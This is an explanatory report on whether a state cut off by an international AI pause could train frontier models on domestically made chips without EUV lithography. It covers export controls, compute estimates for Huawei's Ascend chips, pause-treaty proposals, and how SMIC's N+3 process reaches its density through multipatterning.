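# Whether older-node chips made without EUV can train frontier AI models

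## What it takes to make AI chips and train large models

Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, running together for weeks or months. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. TSMC prints their finest details with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. China cannot buy those machines, and its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, uses an older generation of equipment. SMIC's customers include Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia.

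Anyone who wants to slow AI development by treaty needs to know how much AI such older-generation chips could support. If the states that control the leading supply chain stopped training more powerful models and refused to sell their hardware to a state that continued, that state would have to train on chips it could make itself.

### From wafer to accelerator

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Li (2023) describes the stages that follow in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an article for ASML. Machines lay a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes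 the machine as essentially a projector. It prints the pattern, shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. The resist that the light hits usually becomes soluble and washes away, and etching cuts the exposed pattern into the material below. Bombarding parts of the silicon with ions then changes how well those parts conduct, which creates transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The factory, or fab, builds up dozens of layers this way, over thousands of steps. Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

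Some of those dies will not work, because stray particles and process faults leave defects across the wafer, and a defect in the wrong place ruins a die. Yield, the share of dies that are usable, falls exponentially as die area grows, according to Epoch AI. If half the dies of a given size have no defects, only about a quarter of dies twice that size will have none, since both halves have to be clean. Designers reduce the loss by building in spare parts. Nvidia's chips contain fuses that can shut off a faulty section, so a defect usually slows the chip somewhat but leaves the rest of it working, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

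A finished accelerator contains a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM consists of stacked memory dies that store data and feed it to the logic die fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Thousands of very fine wires connect the two. An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense, so both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that contains copper wiring but no working circuits. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power in one package place several dies side by side on the interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The word "chip" can mean a bare die or the whole package, but in discussions of AI chips it usually means the package.

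### Nodes and the light that prints them

A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "7nm" and "5nm" no longer give the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number does mean that transistors sit closer together. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI. A chip design is specific to its node because the designer develops and tests the circuit using technical data that the fab provides for one process, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes. A company that loses its fab therefore cannot simply send the same files to another one.

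Smaller transistors can be packed more closely, so a chip can fit more arithmetic units in the same area. They also run faster and use less energy, as CSET's *AI Chips* explains. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges capacitance in the transistor and its wiring, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Smaller parts have less capacitance and can often run at a lower voltage. Chips made on an older node can do the same arithmetic, but they need more silicon and more electricity to do it.

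How small a chip's features can be depends heavily on the wavelength of the light used to print them. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light and can print 38 nm features (ASML, *Light and lasers*). Engineers call them immersion machines because a film of water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light. DUV machines can print features smaller than their normal limit through multipatterning, which builds up one fine layer with several masks and repeated passes (Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*).

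### Counting the arithmetic

Training runs text through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the process uses. For a language model a simple approximation gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

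The six is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed per parameter for each training token. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

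"Active" matters because many large models now use a design called mixture of experts. Some layers in such a model contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The others do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the count. If a model has 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion of them on any one token, training on a trillion tokens still takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The design saves arithmetic but needs more HBM and network capacity, because all 100 billion parameters have to sit in memory and the chips have to send each token to wherever its experts are.

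The formula covers a single training run over a fixed body of text. It leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments, and it undercounts reinforcement learning, in which the model also has to generate the text it learns from. Cost estimates based on the final run have the same gaps. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. CSIS cites researcher Nathan Lambert's objection that the final run is a very poor guide to a model's actual cost.

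Clusters also fall well short of their rated speed, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory and from one another. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a cluster's peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations:

MFU = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a rated peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 1,000 chips would finish the 6 × 10^22 FLOP run in about 42 hours with an MFU of 40 percent, or about 83 hours with an MFU of 20 percent.

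To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's rated peak speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. The 950DT counts as about half an H100. As Epoch AI cautions, the conversion ignores memory, networking and software. Two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore take very different amounts of time to finish the same training run.

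### A pause with one state outside

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed proposal for a pause, in which a coalition of states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The coalition would also forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. It would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking inputs to states that stayed out, and impose sanctions where those controls fell short.

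The United States and China lead that coalition together, and Scher and colleagues consider both essential. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. That estimate applies if China can still obtain some foreign hardware. It is harder to judge what would happen if a coalition of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands paused its own frontier training (training models at or beyond the best of the day) and cut China off from foreign hardware at the same time.

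Such a coalition would hold the main chokepoints that Epoch AI identifies: TSMC's fabs, ASML's EUV machines, and the HBM made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It could refuse to supply finished accelerators and memory, chipmaking tools, and the parts and servicing that keep those tools running. It could also stop renting out computing power through its cloud services. The outside state would keep its own fabs, the machines already installed in them and any foreign chips it had imported. Those chips might meet its needs for a while, but they age and fail, so a pause that lasted many years would leave it dependent on domestic production. China is the hardest case for such an embargo because no other likely outsider has as developed a chip industry.

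### The controls already in place

Parts of this embargo exist today. During the first Trump administration, the United States put Huawei and SMIC on its Entity List, which requires licenses for exports to them. In 2020 it extended its controls to any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that fell just within the limits, and sold them legally for about a year until the United States tightened the rule. The United States added controls on HBM in December 2024. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to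 China*). Its immersion DUV machines also need export licenses, a requirement that the Dutch government extended to two older models in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

In January 2026 the United States dropped its presumption against licensing Nvidia's H200 for China and began to review applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

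The US began controlling cloud access on November 19. Shipping advanced chips to any data center in the world now requires a license if the data center gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is roughly equal to 750 H100s. Chipmaking tools remain the largest gap between current controls and a full embargo. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

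### What counts as a frontier model

People who ask whether a state could "train a frontier model" may have any of three targets in mind. The easiest to state is a fixed compute threshold, a number of FLOP set in a law or agreement. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 and estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model, at about 4 × 10^24, had already passed it. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that the government later withdrew, used a threshold of 10^26 for its controls on model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. At 40 percent MFU, the 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days but would need almost eight years to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in 29 days would take 100,000 such chips, assuming MFU stayed at 40 percent in a cluster that large.

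A moving frontier is set by the best models and largest training runs at the time. In early 2025 CSIS cited an Epoch AI estimate that the computing resources behind leading models were growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a state spent two years building a cluster to match today's largest run, the largest run would be about 21 times as large by the time it finished. No pause is in force, so Huawei and its customers face a moving frontier now.

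A frozen frontier is the level of the best models and largest training runs on the day a pause takes effect. If the frontier is frozen, the same two years of building would bring the outside state level with the coalition, and slower chips would delay that. The compute it needs could shrink if its researchers found algorithms that reached the same capability with fewer operations.

The answer may depend on which of these targets is meant. A state with slow, scarce and power-hungry chips might pass a training threshold of 10^24 FLOP within weeks and, after some years, match the frontier as it stood on a fixed date, but still fall further behind the current frontier every year.

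## Three answers to the question

Published answers fall into three groups. Huawei's leaders and some industry analysts think older-node chips can train frontier models, but less efficiently. Researchers who compare Huawei's total output with Nvidia's think domestic chips cannot keep China at the frontier this decade as the frontier advances. People who draft agreements to pause AI think the answer depends partly on the pause, which would stop the frontier from advancing and cut supplies to a state outside the agreement.

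### More chips, more time and more power

Huawei accepts that its chips will stay behind. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech from September 2025, deputy chairman Eric Xu repeated his reasoning from a year earlier. He said that AI had become the main source of demand for computing power, and that mainland China would trail in manufacturing nodes for a relatively long time and could rely only on nodes it can use. Huawei therefore seeks gains from how it connects chips, mainly through the SuperPoD, a group of machines that work as one logical computer. In its announcement of the speech, Huawei (2025) described the aim as meeting long-term demand for computing, which is more modest than matching Nvidia. Xu was also using the speech to advertise a product.

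Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, apply similar reasoning to training. Tech Buzz China is a newsletter on Chinese technology, and Ryan Cunningham is an analyst who models AI hardware. Their first premise is that a frontier run does not require a fixed number of chips, because a smaller or slower cluster can finish the same run given more time.

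They also argue that good models need less computation than their size suggests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion tokens and estimate that training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP that US rules once used as a marker for frontier training, yet Western commentators have called K3 a frontier-class model.

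Developers can also design a model around the weaknesses of their chips. The delivery company Meituan did this with LongCat-2.0, which it reports training on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If all these premises hold, a training run on Chinese hardware differs from one on Nvidia's only in needing more chips, time, power and engineering. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that it takes eight to ten Ascend chips to match one Nvidia GB300 in training. They conclude that export controls may increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models, and have less effect on whether they can build them at all.

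The weak point is the condition that the cluster keeps working. One slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham themselves are less certain that a large Ascend cluster would stay productive for months. They also warn that the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. At one fifth, a K3-scale program would need about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Chips from other Chinese makers could run some of the experiments, but they use different software and networks, so a lab cannot easily add them to an Ascend cluster for the main run.

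DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training. This shows which hardware they prefer while they have a choice, but it is weaker evidence of what they could do under an embargo, which would gradually remove that choice.

### Weaker chips, and fewer of them

Epoch AI asks whether Huawei can close its gap with Nvidia. A company's total output of computing power is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips it makes, and Huawei is behind on both.

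Performance suffers because SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC's. Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030, since TSMC will keep improving too. Huawei can put more silicon in each package, and from 2030 it plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend chips. Nvidia is doing the same things with denser dies and should have stacked logic two years before Huawei. For now, the supply of HBM limits the number of chips.

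Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the rated performance. Together, these shortfalls would leave Huawei with about 25 times less computing power. The gap in memory supply should shrink as China learns to make more HBM, but Nvidia's lead in performance per chip is growing. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

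Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had made a similar case when the US government decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he calls aggregate computing power the best single metric of a country's AI hardware production. He tested a deliberately generous forecast in which Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The aggregate computing power of Huawei's chips still fell relative to Nvidia's, from about 5 percent in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster.

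McGuire thought 800,000 was twice the highest public estimate for 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make about that many, but still puts Huawei's 2026 output below 4 percent of Nvidia's. The conclusion about Huawei's share has held up better than the forecasts of chip numbers behind it. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a figure below 1 percent. It counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the combined output of Huawei's US competitors.

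McGuire is more pessimistic than Epoch AI about Chinese manufacturing. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a lower rated performance than the older 910C, and he suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips at all. Epoch AI's milder explanation is that Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer. They also disagree about large systems. Epoch AI considers these Huawei's strongest area and thinks they could narrow the gap in practice, though it finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume they erase it. McGuire objects that Huawei cannot make enough chips to fill many of them.

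CSIS also favors export controls but expects less from them. In early 2025 it concluded that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to build an alternative to Nvidia, and that the United States could not realistically expect a lead of more than a year or two. It also saw a credible path for Huawei and DeepSeek to build a cluster of a million Ascend chips.

That last claim is weak evidence that domestic chips can train frontier models. The logic dies for those million chips came from TSMC, which had made more than two million of them for Huawei's shell companies, and most of the HBM came from Samsung. An outside state could not repeat those purchases under an embargo. CSIS thought the most plausible plan was to train models on Nvidia chips and run the finished models on Ascends.

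CSIS and Epoch AI also name different bottlenecks, though both could have been right when they wrote. CSIS reported that SMIC was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection, while Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year. Epoch AI, writing about 18 months later, expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and treats memory as the tighter limit.

### Enough for one run, or a share of the world's compute

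Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Cunningham estimates the computing power that one model needs, while Epoch AI and McGuire use percentages to compare one company's output with another's. A state can have a tiny share of the world's computing power and still have enough for a large training run.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run the size of K3's in about seven weeks. That cluster is equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. Based on Epoch AI's figures for 2026, it would take about 3 percent of Huawei's output and equal about 0.1 percent of Nvidia's, so Huawei could supply it even if its output were 25 times smaller than Nvidia's.

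McGuire's own numbers support the same conclusion. He argues that Huawei's systems will be scarce, calculating that even on generous assumptions Huawei could make only about 600 of its 8,192-chip SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks. But six SuperPoDs hold about 49,000 chips, roughly the size of the cluster that Cunningham describes, so 600 would be enough for a hundred such clusters if Huawei could build them and had no other use for the chips.

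Shares matter more if the frontier keeps moving. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that Epoch AI defines frontier models as the ten trained with the most compute at the time of their release, so a state could train a larger model every year and never have a frontier one.

A gap in computing power can be turned into a rough gap in time. If the compute behind leading models keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it takes just over two years to grow by a factor of 25. Better algorithms add another factor of three a year, by an estimate that CSIS also cites, and with those gains included it takes about 15 months:

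ln 25 ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 2.1 years

ln 25 ÷ ln (4.6 × 3) ≈ 1.2 years

This assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and put the same fraction of their chips into their largest run. On those assumptions, Epoch AI's 25-fold gap is consistent with the lead of a year or two that CSIS described. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM and its output fell to 1 percent of Nvidia's, the same calculation would give a delay of about three years, or 21 months with algorithms included. A government could shorten the delay by concentrating its chips on one project.

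If the largest training runs grow fast enough, a low share of the world's compute will eventually be too little for even one of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030 and would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Huawei gave all of them to a single lab, they might not be enough for such a run.

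### What a pause would change

A pause would help the outside state by halting progress at the frontier and hurt it by cutting off foreign supplies. The existing proposals focus more on cutting off supply than on what happens if the outside state has its own chip industry.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if they met the safety standards of an international AI agency. Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies without China, which would make it similar to the coalition considered here.

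He expects denial to work partly because AI chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that old ones cannot compete for long. That argument holds only if frontier models keep advancing. If the coalition stopped training larger models, an old chip would lose value only as it wore out or became too expensive to run.

Belfield also warns that denying chips to a state encourages it to smuggle them, find algorithms that need less compute, and build its own supply chain, but he argues that existing export controls already create these incentives. In 2024 he judged an independent supply chain to be "years if not decades away". A complete one may still be that far off, but to train a particular model a state needs only enough working fabs and memory to fill one cluster, and it can use leftover foreign tools and parts while they last.

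The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further into the supply chain. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. Article VI requires monitoring of the factories, from HBM and logic die production through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The coalition's executive council may also cap annual AI chip production so that no member can build up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead.

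Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to non-member states. Sales of other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made at 28nm or better, also need authorization. Between members, chip sales are normally approved, but equipment sales need the consensus of the executive council. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer.

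They measure danger in absolute terms, arguing that the number of unmonitored chips matters and not just their share of the world's stock. Article V limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents in memory as well as computing power, so nine Ascend 950DTs with 144 GB each would already exceed the limit. By this standard, an outside state with 1 percent of Nvidia's output would still be a serious problem.

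Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has "an emerging domestic supply chain", but they can treat it as a minor complication because China belongs to their coalition and inspectors would be inside its factories. If China stayed out, inspectors would have no access to SMIC or to Chinese memory plants, and the coalition would have to rely on export controls, intelligence and sanctions. If those fail, the draft allows members to disrupt dangerous AI development by other means.

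Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the size of training runs. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, then obtains enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data center. Because of the cap, that state would be on roughly equal footing with the leading members, however many more chips they owned.

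Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build. He assumes that members could not reliably predict or prevent an outsider's buildup. They would probably have more warning if the outsider had to make its own chips, since producing enough for a large cluster could take longer than constructing the building.

The training compute cap in the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would give no warning if China did not join. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that LongCat-2.0, a Chinese model, took about 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times the proposed limit. China would find it harder to reach the level at which the agreement froze frontier models.

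### Where the answers part

Which answer is right depends on ten narrower questions:

1. How far can SMIC go without EUV? McGuire describes it as stuck at 7nm, while Epoch AI expects processes up to a 5nm class this decade.
2. How many usable processor dies does SMIC get from each wafer, and what do they cost? A low yield can be overcome with more wafers, but only if there are enough of them.
3. How much HBM can China make? This decides how many of those dies become accelerators that are fit for training.
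4. Would the fabs keep running without foreign parts, materials and servicing? An embargo could reduce today's output as well as slow its growth.
5. How fast are Ascend chips in practice, and how much electricity do they use for the same work?
6. Can Huawei's networks make thousands of weaker chips work as one machine? Xu's strategy depends on it.
7. What have Chinese labs already trained on Chinese chips? A completed run is better evidence than a specification, provided that the hardware and the amount of training are clear.
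8. How many chips, how much time and how much money would a frontier-scale run take on Ascends?
9. How much more than the coalition would a state be willing to pay? A high cost multiple might stop a company and still be acceptable to a government.
10. How quickly could the outside state catch up once the frontier stopped moving, and how much would better algorithms help?

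## How SMIC prints 7nm-class and 5nm-class chips without EUV

The finest lines on SMIC's newest chips repeat about every 32 nm, less than half the spacing that its lithography machines can print in one exposure. To make them, SMIC prints coarser lines and then multiplies them through deposition and etching. It has made three generations of 7nm-class chips this way. A fourth and fifth generation look possible in theory, but they would need more steps and leave less room for error.

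### The limit of a single exposure

Chipmakers describe closely packed lines by their pitch, which is the width of one line plus one gap. Half of that distance, the half-pitch, is the usual measure of what a lithography machine can resolve. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* gives the formula:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect, and k1 covers the rest of the process. Engineers can lower k1 with various refinements, but physics stops them at 0.25. The best immersion DUV machines have an NA of 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, close to the floor, they can print:

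0.28 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

A half-pitch of 40 nm means a pitch of 80 nm. Even at the physical limit, the pitch would be about 71 nm, so better masks and resists cannot get a DUV machine to 32 nm in one exposure. An EUV machine can, because its wavelength is a fourteenth as long. *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026) puts the limit of a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, at a pitch of 26 nm for parallel lines.

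### Turning one printed line into four

The most direct way past the limit is to split a pattern between several exposures. The fab prints lines 80 nm apart and etches them into the layer below. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints another set of lines shifted by 40 nm, and etches again, which leaves lines at a 40 nm pitch. This is called litho-etch-litho-etch, and a fab can add a third or fourth round.

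Each new set of lines has to land exactly between the old ones. If the new lines land 3 nm too far to the right, the gap to the right of each one shrinks by 3 nm and the gap to the left grows by 3 nm. This misplacement is called overlay error. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an overlay accuracy of 1.6 nm for an older ASML scanner approved for China, and less than 1 nm for ASML's latest immersion model, which China cannot buy. An error of 1.6 nm is 8 percent of a 20 nm gap, and errors from several exposures can add up.

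Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids most of this problem because a thin film, rather than another exposure, sets the position of the new lines. The fab prints temporary lines, called mandrels, and coats them evenly with the film. It then etches straight down, which clears the film from the tops of the mandrels and the floor between them but leaves it on the mandrels' sides. Removing the mandrels leaves two thin walls, called spacers, for each mandrel, so an 80 nm pitch becomes 40 nm.

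Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS* (2019) describes test patterns that began with a printed pitch of 128 nm and ended at 32 nm. If the final lines are to be 16 nm wide, the sequence works like this:

1. The fab prints mandrels 48 nm wide at a pitch of 128 nm, which is well within the reach of a DUV machine.
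2. It forms a 16 nm spacer on each side of every mandrel and removes the mandrels. The spacers stand 64 nm apart, center to center.
3. It uses those narrow lines as new mandrels, forms 16 nm spacers on their sides, and removes them. The pitch is now 32 nm.

"Quadruple" refers to the number of lines, not exposures. SAQP needs only one exposure to create its lines, and deposition and etching machines do most of the extra work.

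The spacing still depends on the width of the original mandrel. If the fab prints it 2 nm too wide, the spacing between the final lines will repeat in the sequence 32, 34, 32 and 30 nm instead of staying at 32 nm. Engineers call this pitch walking. Because an error in one printed line affects every line made from it, the fab has to control both the exposure and the thickness of two films to within about a nanometer.

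An industry roadmap, ITRS (2015), put the practical limits of immersion lithography at a half-pitch of roughly 40 nm for a single exposure, 20 nm for pattern doubling and 10 nm for quadrupling (SAQP). SAQP can therefore reach a pitch of about 20 nm, finer than the 26 nm pitch that a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. *Circuit-Guided Exploration* rates the relative cost of SAQP as medium and EUV as high. If a chip consisted only of long parallel lines, SMIC would lose little by not having EUV.

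### Cut masks and the cost of extra steps

A circuit also needs lines that start and stop in particular places, but spacers form continuous lines, so the fab has to print at least one more mask, called a cut, trim or block mask, to remove the unneeded pieces. This extra mask brings back overlay error. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) explains that if the trim mask shifts, the edges it forms shift too, making the line too wide or too narrow, while edges formed by spacers stay in place. Designers can reduce the effect by arranging neighboring circuit blocks so that spacers form as many edges as possible.

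Cuts can also be too close together for one DUV mask. In *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*, a semiconductor forum discussion of an article Nenni posted, one contributor estimated that moving from 5nm to 3nm without EUV would raise the number of cut masks on one metal layer from two to four. The lines on the next layer up would need no new method. The contributor also linked forecasts of very low yield at SMIC to repeated litho-etch, and considered SAQP much simpler, though better suited to long lines with few different spacings.

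Every additional mask requires another round of coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and measurement, which takes machine time away from other wafers and gives each die another chance to fail. If each step ruined only one die in a thousand, 100 extra steps would ruin almost 10 percent of them. According to the article that Nenni posted, a 5nm process needs one EUV exposure, or two at most, where DUV needs at least four. That comparison probably describes the most difficult layers, since features on a chip's higher layers are far enough apart to print with a single DUV exposure.

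The number of patterning steps tends to fall where a single EUV exposure replaces several DUV steps. But IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), a later industry roadmap, concludes that EUV will not replace multipatterning and that chipmakers will probably use double patterning with EUV too. TSMC can choose the cheaper method for each layer, while SMIC has to use DUV for all of them.

### SMIC's three 7nm-class processes

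SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. It was shipping N+1 chips by 2022, and N+2 followed in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, a Huawei phone processor. The Kirin 9030, in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, uses N+3. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* adds that SMIC made this progress with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

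The most detailed public evidence about N+3 comes from a lab run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through a Kirin 9030 and photographed its structures with an electron microscope. They did the same with a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, its improved 7nm process, which uses some EUV.

Three of their measurements matter most for density. Gate pitch is the distance between neighboring transistor gates. Cell height is the height of the rows in which designers place standard circuit blocks. Metal pitch is the spacing of the wires, where M0 is the lowest wiring layer and M1 and M2 are above it. The N+2 values below are calculated from the percentage changes that STEEL Team and colleagues report. The density figure assumes that density rises in proportion as cells shrink.

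| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 is about 22 percent denser than N+2 and 5 percent denser than N6. To reach that density, SMIC needed tighter wiring than TSMC uses on N6. The M0 layer on N+3 is too fine for double patterning, and its wires alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which is consistent with SAQP. SMIC also appears to use SAQP for the transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, reducing a printed pitch of 128 nm to 32 nm. M1 and M2 are consistent with SADP. To make M1 at a 38 nm pitch, SMIC has to print mandrels 76 nm apart, the finest pattern that ASML's best immersion machines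 can print. On N6, the same layers need no more than double patterning.

Lithography accounts for only part of the gain. SMIC also limits each transistor to two fins, leaves less space between neighboring cells, and places the electrical contact directly above the working part of the gate, a technique N6 does not use. These choices save area, but they weaken the transistors or make the process harder to control.

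N+3 is 38 percent less dense overall than the densest version of 18A, Intel's newest process, even though its 32.5 nm wire pitch is smaller than the 36 nm that Intel ships on 18A. Intel can space its wires further apart because it moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front.

STEEL Team and colleagues caution that their measurements come from a handful of cuts, so figures of a few nanometers are approximate. The cuts can show whether a layer was printed with double or quadruple patterning, but not what wavelength of light was used. The team found only one type of standard cell in the chip and took few samples of the upper wiring, so other areas may differ. A cross-section of a finished chip also cannot show how many other chips on the wafer failed or how much the wafer cost. The Kirin 9030 is a phone processor of about 140 square millimeters, so SMIC's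 ability to sell it does not prove that the same process can make AI dies several times that size in useful numbers.

### What "5nm-class" can fairly mean

The research company TechInsights had examined the same processor six months earlier. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology that remains "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which examines how SMIC made each layer, repeats that finding.

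STEEL Team and colleagues treat about 138 million transistors per square millimeter as equal to TSMC's 5nm process, N5. In the STEEL measurements, N+3 is 18 percent less dense than that and has closed only about a fifth of the density gap between N6 and N5. It can fairly be called "improved 7nm" or "6nm-class", but not "5nm-class". SMIC would earn the 5nm-class label with a process that came close to N5 in density and produced enough working chips to sell. Even then, the label would not imply equal cost, speed or power use.

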